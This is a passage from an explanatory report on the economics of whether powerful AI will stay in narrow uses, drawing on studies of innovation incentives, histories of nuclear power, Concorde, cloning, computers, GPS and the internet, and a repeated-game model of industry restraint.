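A promise restrains an aggressive state only if the state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain. Money the state has already spent makes no difference, because keeping the promise won't bring it back. Patell and Guest add that powerful AI would make this condition harder to meet. A penalty that looks enormous today may look small to a country that AI has made far richer, and a later government may not share the intentions of the one that made the promise.

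Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave, and Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, so that the host country could seize them if the United States broke its word. Patell and Guest think a credible promise would be very hard to make to a rival that was sure of American dominance, but more feasible if the rival had realistic doubts about it.

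Restraint of this kind would not have to limit AI to narrow uses at home. A country could promise never to threaten its rivals' survival and still use AI in every office and hospital. The main exception would be a promise not to build any AI with dangerous abilities. Research that helps cure diseases can also help design weapons, so a ban broad enough to reassure rivals might block much useful science.

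Secret, reserved systems would make it harder to reassure rivals, who would have to believe both that the models they know about are safe and that no stronger ones are hidden. Patell and Guest therefore propose more oversight of secret programmes for weapons that AI helped to create. They also suggest that American diplomats emphasise uses that would benefit other countries, such as eradicating diseases. This would give the state a security reason to favour wider civilian use.

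## Does profit steer AI away from the uses that matter most?

Curing a disease can be worth far more to patients than to the company that finds the cure. Economists call the owner's gain from an activity its private value. Its social value is the gain to everyone, including the owner, minus what other people lose. If private and social value differ enough, AI companies could sell every hour of chip time at a good price and leave none for the most transformative uses.

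### How much of its value an innovator keeps

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2 percent of the value of technological progress in American business between 1948 and 2001. They captured roughly 7 percent at first, and competition then reduced the extra profit by about a fifth each year. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices and better products.

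Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep, on average, 2.2 percent of the value their innovations create for society. A share this small discourages innovation in general, but it doesn't by itself favour the wrong innovations. If every innovator kept 2.2 percent, a use worth $1 billion to society would earn its owner $22 million and one worth $500 million would earn $11 million, so the more valuable use would still pay better. Profit would favour less valuable uses only if the share differed between uses, and an average doesn't show how much it differs. Technologies have also transformed economies even though their inventors kept very little of the value.

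### Finding something out and knowing it first

In some activities the owner gains more than society does. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, explained how this happens with knowledge by distinguishing discovery from foreknowledge. Discovery means finding something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as the properties of a metal or a mathematical fact. Foreknowledge means learning early what everyone will soon learn anyway, such as next year's weather.

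In a simplified version of Hirshleifer's example, each farmer owns claims to 200 sacks of corn if next year's weather is good and 80 sacks if it is bad. A claim to a good-weather sack costs 0.3 of a sack today, and a claim to a bad-weather sack costs 0.5. One farmer learns privately that the weather will be good. He sells his 80 bad-weather claims for 40 sacks and uses these to buy 133 good-weather claims. After the harvest he has 333 sacks instead of 200. The total harvest is no larger, so the other farmers have 133 fewer sacks between them.

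The informed farmer may not even plant for the good weather he knows is coming. Suppose each farmer can give up one sack today to plant either a crop that yields 25 more sacks in good weather or one that yields 24 more in bad weather. At current prices, he can sell claims to the bad-weather crop for 12 sacks and claims to the good-weather crop for only 7.5, so he plants for bad weather like everyone else. If all the farmers knew the forecast, they would plant for good weather and each would harvest 25 more sacks.

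Foreknowledge therefore helps society when it becomes public early enough for people to act on it. Traders sometimes publish what they know themselves because, as Hirshleifer points out, someone who has already bought can profit when the news raises the price. An AI system that predicted a drought six months ahead could be very useful if farmers learned of it, but one that predicted a crop report ten minutes before publication would mostly move money from some traders to others.

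Discovery can attract too much effort as well as too little. Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to enforce the patent, mostly without success. But he was the first to know that land suitable for cotton would become more valuable, so he could have profited by speculating in it. Hirshleifer concluded that such profits might be more than enough to reward an inventor or far too little. We therefore can't assume that the market underpays every scientific use of AI.

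### A trading use against a medical use

In a hypothetical example, a company can sell a year of computing power to only one customer. A trading firm would use it to predict crop reports a few minutes before their release. This is worth $10 million to the firm but only $1 million to society, because other traders lose $9 million. A medical laboratory would use it to find new treatments among drugs whose patents have expired. That is worth $100 million to society but only $4 million to the laboratory, because anyone could sell the drugs.

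The company sells the block to the trading firm. The table shows what would change this, counting social value before the cost of computing.

| Situation | Uses that get computing power | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| One block | Trading | $1 million |
| As many blocks as customers want, at $3 million each | Both | $101 million |
| As many blocks as customers want, at $5 million each | Trading | $1 million |
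| One block, with a $7 million prize for the medical result | Medicine | $100 million |

Cheap computing solves this problem even if no one cares about patients. But if a block cost $5 million, the laboratory wouldn't buy one even if chips were plentiful, and a use that earned nothing would need outside money however cheap computing became. A company willing to give up $1 of profit for $2 of social benefit, a preference that Lehr and Restrepo consider, would choose medicine, because it would give up $6 million of profit to create another $99 million of social benefit.

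The example exaggerates the conflict in today's market. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people use its AI much more for programming and writing than for trading, and most programming adds something to economic output. If software firms outbid a medical laboratory, the loss to society is the difference in value between two useful activities. That difference could still be large, but nobody has measured it for AI.

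### Where rewards send talent

In *Entrepreneurship*, Baumol (1990) made the related argument that every society has ambitious and inventive people, and that the rewards on offer largely determine whether they produce something new or capture existing wealth. For example, when a lawsuit can bring a company billions of dollars, its head has reason to choose lawyers over engineers as close advisers.

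Baumol relied on historical examples. Upper-class Romans could respectably grow rich from land, lending and political office, but not from industry or commerce, and Rome made little practical use of some sophisticated inventions. In the later Middle Ages, when industry paid better, people built water mills to saw timber, crush olives and hammer metal. By the early fourteenth century, 68 mills stood along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris. Baumol acknowledged that other causes mattered and that his evidence was not a formal test.

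*Testing Baumol* (Sobel, 2008) compared American states and reported support for Baumol's hypothesis, finding that states with better economic and legal institutions tended to have more productive entrepreneurship. The comparison can't easily rule out the possibility that prosperity leads states to develop better institutions.

Baumol wrote about talent, not computing power. The analogy is reasonable because an owner can switch a chip to a new use much faster than a lawyer can become an engineer. But a chip used for lawsuits or trading is wasted only to the extent that it would have produced something better elsewhere, and we can't tell from Baumol's cases how often that is true of AI.

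### The wrong kind of AI

In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that companies put too much effort into automation that replaces workers but saves little, and too little into tools that would let people do new things, such as helping teachers adapt lessons to each pupil. They blame taxes that fall more heavily on wages than on machines, the business models of large technology companies, and a research culture focused on matching human abilities.

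Suppose a call-centre worker costs $100 a day and an AI system does the same work for $95. The employer saves $5 by replacing her. If the best other job she can find pays $85, society has spent $95 on computing and software to free labour worth $85, a loss of $10. But if the AI system costs only $50, replacing her brings society a gain of $35. The problem is therefore worst when AI is only slightly cheaper than a person, and it should shrink as AI becomes cheaper. (Even then, the worker may be the one who loses.)

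Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, tried to measure how far such effects distort research. In his model, scientists choose which of two technologies to improve, and past progress in one makes further progress in it easier. We can reproduce his main result for automation with this formula:

socially best ratio / actual ratio = (1 − τ)^(σ / (1 − δσ))

The formula compares the best ratio of automation technology to technology that helps workers with the actual ratio. Acemoglu sets the harm that automation does to others (τ) at 0.07, based on how robots affected employment and on the finding that workers who lose a job earn about 15 percent less afterwards. The ease of substituting one technology for the other (σ) is estimated at 1.69, and the degree to which past progress helps later progress (δ) at 0.23. With these values, the best ratio would be about 0.82 times the actual one, or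 18 percent lower. If past progress made no difference, the gap would be about 12 percent.

Correcting this distortion would raise welfare by the equivalent of about 1 percent of consumption, or 0.2 percent if only half of workers earned more than they could elsewhere. Some of Acemoglu's other estimates are larger, including 2 to 3 percent from data on individual firms. But these are all small compared with the gains in Korinek and colleagues' more ambitious scenarios, so the distortion could not keep powerful AI from being transformative.

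Health care may be a stronger case. Acemoglu estimates that companies that mostly treat existing disease charge about 170 percent more than the cost of supplying another unit, compared with 46 percent for those that work mostly on prevention and diagnosis. The higher markup attracts too much research to cures. He calculates that the best ratio of curative to preventive technology is less than half the actual ratio, and that the distortion costs the equivalent of 5 to 6 percent of health-care consumption.

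Acemoglu also compared 71 medical technologies. Prevention gave about 60 percent more healthy years of life per dollar than cures did, which implies a loss of 17 to 18 percent. This is a second estimate of the same problem, so the two losses are not cumulative. He had no research data that separated prevention from cures, and he took the other parameters from medical articles on 279 diseases. Those articles also suggest that need has only a weak effect on research, since a 1 percent increase in a disease's burden in a country led to about 0.11 percent more research on it.

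| Possible distortion | What Acemoglu does with it | How far it applies to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to workers whom machines replace | Models it and makes a rough estimate | The estimate uses patents from 1986 to 2015 and data on robots |
| Higher markups in some uses | Models them and estimates them for health care | For automation he assumes equal markups |
| Fashion among researchers | Describes it without an estimate | Conjecture |
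| Unequal effects on incomes, and failure to coordinate on a better technology | Describes them without an estimate | Conjecture |

Acemoglu asks readers to treat his results with "ample caution". Current AI use is another reason to doubt them, since people often work with Claude instead of handing tasks over to it, and very few firms report cutting jobs because of AI. Developers may still favour automation in what they are trying to build, but that bias isn't obvious in how people use their products.

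### What AI companies have done for science

AI companies do fund some work that brings in little or no direct revenue. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model that was not on sale, and introduced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, they include a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

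Mathematics is discovery in Hirshleifer's sense, and nobody can charge for the use of a theorem, so OpenAI could capture little of the benefit from the knowledge it gave away. But mathematics suits OpenAI unusually well because computers can check the answers, which makes it good material for training and testing models. The manuscripts also advertised what OpenAI's next products might be able to do. They are therefore weak evidence that the company would spend as much on a field without these advantages.

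In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen disputed the credit. It had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If the group would have reached the same result a year later, society gained one year from Claude's help. The publicity could be worth much more to Anthropic than that year is to society. Scientists who fear losing credit may also share less with AI systems, which would make the systems less useful for research.

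AlphaFold, an AI system from Google's DeepMind laboratory that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, has a longer record. DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021 and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, had put predictions for more than 200 million proteins online for free by 2022. When two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the Nobel committee said more than two million people had used it.

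Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded the drug company Isomorphic Labs in November 2021, a few months after the free release. In January 2024 Isomorphic announced agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth $82.5 million upfront and almost $3 billion more if the research succeeded. That May it helped DeepMind present AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. This time DeepMind at first gave researchers only a website with limits on its use. After scientists protested, DeepMind released the code in November for non-commercial work.

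Alphabet gave away the general knowledge first and became more protective as the technology came closer to drug design. The free release had great social value, and Alphabet may have funded it partly in the hope of later profit. Profit also drew the commercial work towards drugs, where Acemoglu estimates that markups are highest.

### Would these projects survive pressure from investors?

A company can have business reasons to fund science. A famous result improves its reputation with customers and governments and attracts researchers who might otherwise go to a rival or a university. The work may also lead to a product, as AlphaFold did. Once a company has trained a model, running it on a scientific problem for a few weeks may cost little compared with the value of the publicity.

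These reasons favour some kinds of science over others. A company's five-hundredth useful proof probably won't make the news the way the first proof of a famous conjecture does. Checking other people's experiments or looking for new uses for old drugs would also bring it little fame or later revenue. Shareholders acting entirely out of self-interest could therefore support the famous projects but want the rest cut.

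OpenAI closed the Sora app but kept its researchers on robotics, which fits this pattern because robots might earn money later. Investor pressure is also likely to grow now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh other goals against profit. They can fund unprofitable science, but they aren't required to spend any particular amount on it.

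Profit from ordinary products can also pay for science indirectly. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit foundation that controls it received a stake of about a quarter of the company and pledged $25 billion, partly for work on curing diseases. If the foundation uses the money to fund medical researchers, they will be able to bid against software firms for computing. In the invented example, a grant of just over $6 million would be enough.

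### Changing what pays

Baumol thought it was much easier to change the rewards than to change what ambitious people want. His examples include requiring a company that brings an antitrust suit and loses to pay both sides' legal costs, and taxing gains on briefly held assets more heavily than gains on assets kept for years. He meant the tax to discourage unproductive takeovers, but a tax on very short-term trading would also lower what traders could bid for computing power. The tax would have to cost the trading firm in the earlier example more than $6 million to change who got the block.

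Acemoglu likewise wants governments to correct measurable harms without trying to pick the most promising inventions. Some evidence suggests that this can redirect research. Philippe Aghion and co-authors, whose data on car patents Acemoglu reuses, found in 2016 that companies developed more clean technology and less dirty technology when fuel prices, including tax, were higher. But governments can tax carbon because they can measure fuel, and it would be much harder to tell which AI programs replace workers and which help them, because the same coding agent can do both.

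Prizes work best when a government knows what it wants. Baumol mentions the ship's chronometer, a clock accurate enough to let sailors work out their longitude. John Harrison built it in the eighteenth century for a large prize from the British government rather than for commercial profit. A prize for a cheap tuberculosis vaccine would be similarly easy to define. But nobody in 1900 could have written the rules of a prize for discovering antibiotics.

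A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Companies were already far along with some of these vaccines when the commitment began, so some of this benefit would probably have come without it. For AI, a similar commitment would pay companies for a finished treatment and let them decide how much computing power to use to find it.

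Some public programs give researchers computing power directly. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began piloting the National AI Research Resource, which offers scientists computing time, data and models from public agencies and private companies. Counting the projects it supports would not measure its effect, because some of the researchers would have found computing power elsewhere. How an agency chooses projects also matters. Acemoglu cites research that found traditional US Defense Department contracts had become less effective over time, while contracts with more open-ended support for new areas produced more successful innovations.

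AlphaFold shows that public money can also influence what a private laboratory works on. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a free archive of protein structures that scientists had contributed since 1971. It tested AlphaFold in a contest that researchers hold every two years to compare prediction methods, which gave the company a clear goal and a public way to win. A medical field without shared data or an agreed test would be much less attractive to an AI company, even if the need were greater.

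## Have earlier powerful technologies stayed in narrow uses?

Some powerful technologies have stayed in narrow uses for decades, while others have spread beyond them within a few years. Nuclear power, supersonic passenger flight and human cloning never spread as widely as people once hoped or feared. Computers, satellite navigation and the internet started with a few military, government or academic users and then reached almost everyone. For each technology, we can ask what it could do, what people used it for, what limited it to those uses, and whether that limit lasted.

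### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that electricity would be "too cheap to meter". In *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Wellock concludes that Strauss was speaking only for himself and that probably nobody took him very seriously. But reactors can supply steady electricity with very little air pollution, and France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from them.

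The rest of the world uses them much less. Nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at 17.5 percent in 1996 and had fallen to 9.0 percent by 2025, according to the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, as cited by RenewEconomy. The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* points out that nuclear output is at a record high and that nuclear's share fell because total electricity supply grew faster. To keep its 1996 share, the industry would have had to produce almost twice as much as it did in 2025.

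Cost and regulation are hard to separate as explanations, because safety rules raise costs. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from a group that researches the future of AI, reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. It attributes this to rules that grew stricter, especially those that changed during construction. Reactors don't have to be that expensive, since South Korea has built them for about a quarter of the American cost.

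Yet reactors can also become very expensive in a country that wants them. France expected to build a reactor at Flamanville in 54 months for €3.2 billion, according to *French Lessons* (2025) by ITIF, an American think tank. It took 17 years and cost €13.2 billion according to its owner, EDF, or €23.7 billion according to the state auditors, who included financing. ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025) attributes the overruns to an over-ambitious design, poor organisation and lost expertise. Some of the complexity came from extra safety features, so regulation may have played a part even there.

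Germany's government decided in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, to close its nuclear reactors. Construction costs can't explain that decision, because the reactors were already built. According to research that AI Impacts cites, closing half of them added about $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused about 1,100 additional early deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit, in avoided waste and accident risk, was worth about $0.2 billion a year. Italy had already closed all its reactors by 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster.

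Regulation held back nuclear power in the United States, but the financial incentive to expand it may have been fairly small anyway. AI Impacts estimates that under better rules, nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. If a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, switched from coal to nuclear, the saving would be $16 billion, or 4 percent of what Americans spend on electricity. Replacing natural gas would save little directly. Most of the remaining benefit would be cleaner air and a more stable climate, which a power company can't charge for.

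The limit on nuclear power has lasted for decades but may now be loosening. Construction began on 11 reactors in 2025, the most since 2010, nine of them in China. In May 2025 the White House ordered reform of the American nuclear regulator. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns that weakening the rules to power AI could lead regulators to tolerate more radiation exposure.

### Supersonic passenger flight

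Concorde, the supersonic airliner built by Britain and France, carried well-off passengers on a few ocean routes from 1976 until 2003. It flew between London and New York in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. People had once expected everyone to be flying supersonic by the early 21st century, according to *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*, a study of the project.

Concorde's economics were poor from the start. By 1980 its estimated development cost had reached £1,134 million, compared with an early estimate of £150 million to £170 million cited by San José State University. Hansard (1980), the record of the British Parliament, also shows that production in Britain had cost £366 million by the end of 1979, while sales had brought in only £146 million. On the French side, sales covered about 46 percent of production costs. The manufacturers lost money on production even before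 counting development costs.

The Congressional Research Service's *Supersonic Passenger Flights* reports that only 14 of the 20 Concordes went to airlines, seven each to the state-owned carriers of Britain and France. Concorde used almost three times as much fuel per passenger mile as ordinary jets. A ticket cost about twice the normal first-class fare, and the aircraft often flew less than half full.

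Noise was the other obstacle. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for six months. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91 to 73 percent, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Other countries also closed their airspace to supersonic flight, and Concorde lost nearly half its planned routes.

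The ban made the economics worse by shrinking the market. Development cost about £81 million per aircraft when divided among 14 aircraft, but would have cost less than £6 million each among 200. Cost was still probably a stronger limit than the ban, because more routes would not have reduced Concorde's fuel consumption, and the airlines had trouble filling seats even over the Atlantic, where the ban didn't apply.

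The American ban may soon end. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to replace it with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the boom's pressure at ground level, about an eighteenth of Concorde's. The FAA published the proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The 1973 ban applies until a final rule replaces it. Whether airlines then buy supersonic aircraft will help show how much the ban mattered.

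### Human reproductive cloning

Human reproductive cloning would produce a child with the same genes as an existing person. In 1997 Ian Wilmut and colleagues showed in Nature that the method works in a mammal. They fused 277 emptied eggs with cells from an adult ewe and got one lamb, Dolly. In 2018 Zhen Liu and colleagues reported in Cell that they had cloned monkeys from fetal cells. They put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers, and two healthy monkeys were born.

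Nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. There is a market for cloned animals, but not for cloned human babies. Breeders clone cattle and horses, and an American company clones pet dogs for about $50,000.

Law is part of the reason. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001, as many other countries have done. In 2005 the UN General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a non-binding declaration against human cloning. The disagreement was mostly about cloning embryos for research. The United States has no federal law that specifically bans reproductive cloning, although the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over it and some states prohibit it.

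Weak demand for cloning probably matters as much. In vitro fertilisation also met strong moral objections when the first IVF baby was born in 1978. It has still led to more than 10 million births, because many couples wanted a child and had no other way to have one. Cloning would help few people whom other fertility treatments can't help, and at the monkeys' success rate it would take about ten surrogate mothers to produce one baby.

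A determined person can break a norm like the one against human cloning. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The limit on human cloning has lasted almost thirty years, but there has never been demand for cloning from millions of paying customers.

### Computers

The US Army funded ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables, and the Census Bureau received the first UNIVAC in 1951. These machines could in principle do any calculation, but experts doubted one design would suit many purposes. In 1956 Howard Aiken, who had designed an early calculating machine at Harvard, said it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine designed to solve differential equations also suited a department store's billing.

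The British catering company J. Lyons built its own computer, LEO, and used it from 1951 to work out the value of its bakeries' output. High prices, unreliable parts and a lack of programs kept most other firms from using computers. Remington Rand built only 46 of the original UNIVACs. IBM then built almost 2,000 units of its 650 model, introduced in 1954, and more than 10,000 of the 1401, announced in 1959. Rental of the 1401 started at about $2,500 a month.

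Computers spread beyond their first narrow uses within about fifteen years. Nordhaus estimated in 2007 that computing performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the measure. But American productivity growth didn't clearly speed up until the mid-1990s, a delay comparable to that of factory electrification.

### Satellite navigation

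The American military designed the Global Positioning System (GPS) in the 1970s to guide its ships, aircraft and weapons. The same signals could guide anyone with a receiver. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. President Reagan's government then promised that civilians could use GPS for free once it was complete.

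For most of the 1990s, the US military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, causing errors of up to 100 metres. This limit was hard to maintain. Another part of the government, the Coast Guard, broadcast corrections that removed most of the error. The military suspended the limit during the Gulf War because many of its own soldiers were using civilian receivers, and President Clinton ended it permanently in May 2000.

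In a 2019 study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Alan O'Connor and colleagues estimated that GPS had brought the American private sector about $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s. About 90 percent of those benefits had come since 2010, when phones with cheap receivers were spreading. GPS therefore needed both permission for civilian use and cheap receivers before it could become widely useful.

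### The early internet

From 1986 the US National Science Foundation paid for NSFNET, a network that linked universities and became the internet's main long-distance connection in the United States. It could carry commercial traffic as easily as scientific data, but the terms of the foundation's subsidy allowed only traffic that supported research and education.

The rule encouraged companies to build an alternative, which was the foundation's intention according to *A Brief History of the Internet* (1997), by Barry Leiner and co-authors, several of whom had helped to design the internet. The foundation let regional networks take commercial customers but kept business traffic off the national network, so those customers needed private long-distance networks. By 1991 three commercial networks had agreed to carry one another's traffic. Congress relaxed the restriction in 1992, and the foundation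 closed its network in April 1995. The number of computers on the internet rose from about 1.3 million in January 1993 to about 72 million in January 2000.

The limit lasted less than ten years. The internet's technical standards were public, so nobody needed the foundation's network or its permission to carry business traffic.

### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

AI Impacts has looked for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. Besides nuclear power, it investigated geoengineering and challenge trials. Geoengineering here means releasing particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. In challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works.

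AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, and that not using challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines cost a similar amount in total. These sums look enormous, but it is much less clear that anyone would have been paid them. A country that cooled the planet would cool it for everyone and couldn't charge other countries for it. Pfizer and Moderna would not necessarily have sold more vaccine by finishing two months earlier.

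AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the difficulty of capturing the technologies' value as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI Impacts expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and AI companies' revenues support this. The cases are therefore better evidence that norms can stop a technology with large social value than that they can stop one with large private value.

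The way AI Impacts found its cases also limits what we can conclude from them. According to the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, its researchers brainstormed, asked other people, searched related writing and then picked a promising example. This is a sensible way to learn whether and how people resist a technology, but it can't show how often they do, because the researchers weren't looking for cases in which people gave in.

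Adding computers, GPS and the internet doesn't solve this problem, because anyone could pick three technologies that stayed in narrow uses and three that spread, or one and five. People remember Concorde because it was spectacular, but they have forgotten hundreds of duller inventions that never left a laboratory or a single industry. They may also forget that a technology now used everywhere once had only a few users. These cases show that both outcomes are possible, but we can't use them to estimate how likely either is for AI.

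Researchers could estimate that only by choosing technologies before knowing what became of them. Richard Albright came close in 2002, when he checked 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. Expert judges considered about 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in the other fields. These figures don't show whether the technologies stayed in narrow uses, because a prediction could count as correct even if the innovation wasn't widely used.

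### How AI compares

Several conditions recur in these histories. The table compares the six technologies with frontier AI, where training a new model is very different from running a copy of a finished one.

| Technology | Cost over time | Ease of copying | Suppliers | Visible harm | Large physical site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Rose in most countries after 1970 | Hard | Few | Rare but famous accidents | Yes |
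| Supersonic flight | Stayed high | Hard | Very few | Sonic booms | Yes |
| Human cloning | Unknown | Possible for a skilled laboratory | None | Failed animal pregnancies | No |
| Computers | Fell very fast | Hard for machines, easy for programs | Many by the 1960s | Little at first | Only at first |
| Satellite navigation | Receivers became cheap | Easy for receivers, hard for satellites | One at first, now several | Little | Ground stations and satellites |
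| Internet | Fell fast | Easy, thanks to public standards | Many | Little at first | No single one |
| Training frontier AI | Rising for the newest models | Hard | Few | Mostly indirect | Yes |
| Running a copied model | Falling fast for a given ability | Easy with the file and enough chips | Potentially many | Depends on the use | Not for smaller models |

AI's costs resemble those of computers much more than those of reactors. Gundlach and co-authors estimate that the cost of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, faster than almost anything in the history of computing. The cost of training the newest models has risen, by a factor of about 2.4 a year according to a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI. But developers can spread that cost over hundreds of millions of users, whereas Concorde's manufacturers could spread theirs over only 14 aircraft.

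Narrow use can keep a technology's costs high. AI Impacts notes that the cost of a new technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, two doublings reduce it to 64 percent of the original and ten reduce it to about 11 percent. When countries stopped building reactors, they also stopped learning how to build them cheaply. AI developers are less likely to have this problem, because a few uses such as programming already pay for much further development. AI Impacts is very uncertain how much limits on deployment would slow AI development.

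Training a frontier model is the part of AI most like running a nuclear plant, because it needs a large building, a lot of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, all of which a government can find. AI Impacts thinks the lessons of nuclear power will apply better to AI if powerful systems continue to need such facilities. However, an inspector can recognise a reactor under construction, but a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine.

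A finished model is a file. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers can give some users a less capable version than others, much as the supplier of GPS could give some users a worse signal in the 1990s. Developers did this in 2026 when they limited the strongest hacking functions to vetted customers. Once a developer publishes the file, as with open-weight models, anyone with enough chips can run it, and the developer loses that control.

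The number of suppliers also makes it harder to keep AI in narrow uses than it was to maintain the early limits on GPS and the internet. The American military could reduce the accuracy of GPS because no rival offered a better signal worldwide. The National Science Foundation couldn't keep businesses off the internet for long because companies could build their own networks. Several companies in more than one country sell capable general models, so a customer refused by one can usually go to another.

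Visible harm is the condition most likely to change suddenly. People in Oklahoma City heard the booms every day, but most people have never noticed an AI system harming them. The security breaches by AI agents in 2026 contributed to delays of weeks or months in developing and releasing some models, a far milder response than nuclear power faced after Chernobyl and Fukushima. A deadly accident might provoke a much stronger reaction. Germany could close its reactors because it knew where every one was. A government could likewise order a company to switch off a model that ran only on the company's servers, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

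## Is narrow use a stable equilibrium?

Narrow use of AI could last without firms having to make or enforce an agreement. If using AI for more tasks costs a firm more than it brings in, the firm will stay with a few tasks whatever its rivals do. Airlines didn't need an agreement to keep Concorde to a few routes, because more routes would have lost them money.

If cost is what keeps AI use narrow, the limit lasts only until costs fall far enough. Suppose an AI system for managing a warehouse would save its owner $20,000 a year but cost $100,000 a year. If the cost falls by 30 percent a year, the system will be worth buying in five years. If it falls fivefold a year, as some estimates suggest for the computing cost of a fixed level of ability, the owner will break even after one year. But much of the cost may be installation and staff time, which get cheaper far more slowly.

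If wider use of AI would already be profitable, each firm gains by using it more widely. Use then stays narrow only if firms, developers or governments hold back together, and each expects that it would lose more than it gained if it stopped. Firms may also wrongly believe that wider use is unprofitable, but one rival that makes it work will correct the mistake.

### When would restraint hold?

Suppose five AI companies agree not to sell agents that can run whole departments. Economists analyse such agreements as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to each other's past choices. Each company earns r per period while all of them keep to the agreement. A company that breaks it earns b per period until its rivals respond by selling such agents too, k periods later. After that, it faces competition and earns c per period.

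The discount factor, δ, measures how much a company cares about the future. If δ is 0.9, a dollar of profit in the next period is worth 90 cents today. Keeping to the agreement forever is worth r / (1 − δ), while breaking it is worth [b(1 − δ^k) + cδ^k] / (1 − δ). Restraint therefore holds if:

δ^k ≥ (b − r) / (b − c)

In an invented example, r is 10, b is 25 and c is 6, so the right side is 15/19, or about 0.79. If rivals respond after one period, δ must be at least 0.79. If they respond after two, δ must be at least 0.89, because the company that breaks the agreement earns high profits for longer. The threat to respond is believable because, once one company has broken the agreement, the others earn more by competing than by continuing to hold back.

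A company that discounts future profits at 10 percent a year has a δ of about 0.91. It would keep to the agreement if rivals responded within two years, but not if they took three. If the market also had a 10 percent chance of disappearing each year, δ would fall to about 0.82, and the company would keep to the agreement only if rivals responded within one year.

The table shows how the required δ rises when conditions change. All the payoffs are invented.

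| Situation | r | b | c | Lowest δ if rivals respond after one period | After two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 25 | 6 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Twice as many companies | 5 | 25 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Outsiders take some of the customers | 7 | 25 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| The first to break keeps part of its lead | 10 | 25 | 9 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| The first to break keeps a large lead | 10 | 25 | 12 | Restraint fails | Restraint fails |

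Restraint is harder to maintain with more companies, because each gets a smaller share of the market while all hold back, and one that stops holding back can still win many customers. It also becomes more likely that at least one company is short of money or misjudges the others. If each company independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping its word, there would be a 77 percent chance that all of them did so in a group of five, but only a 60 percent chance in a group of ten.

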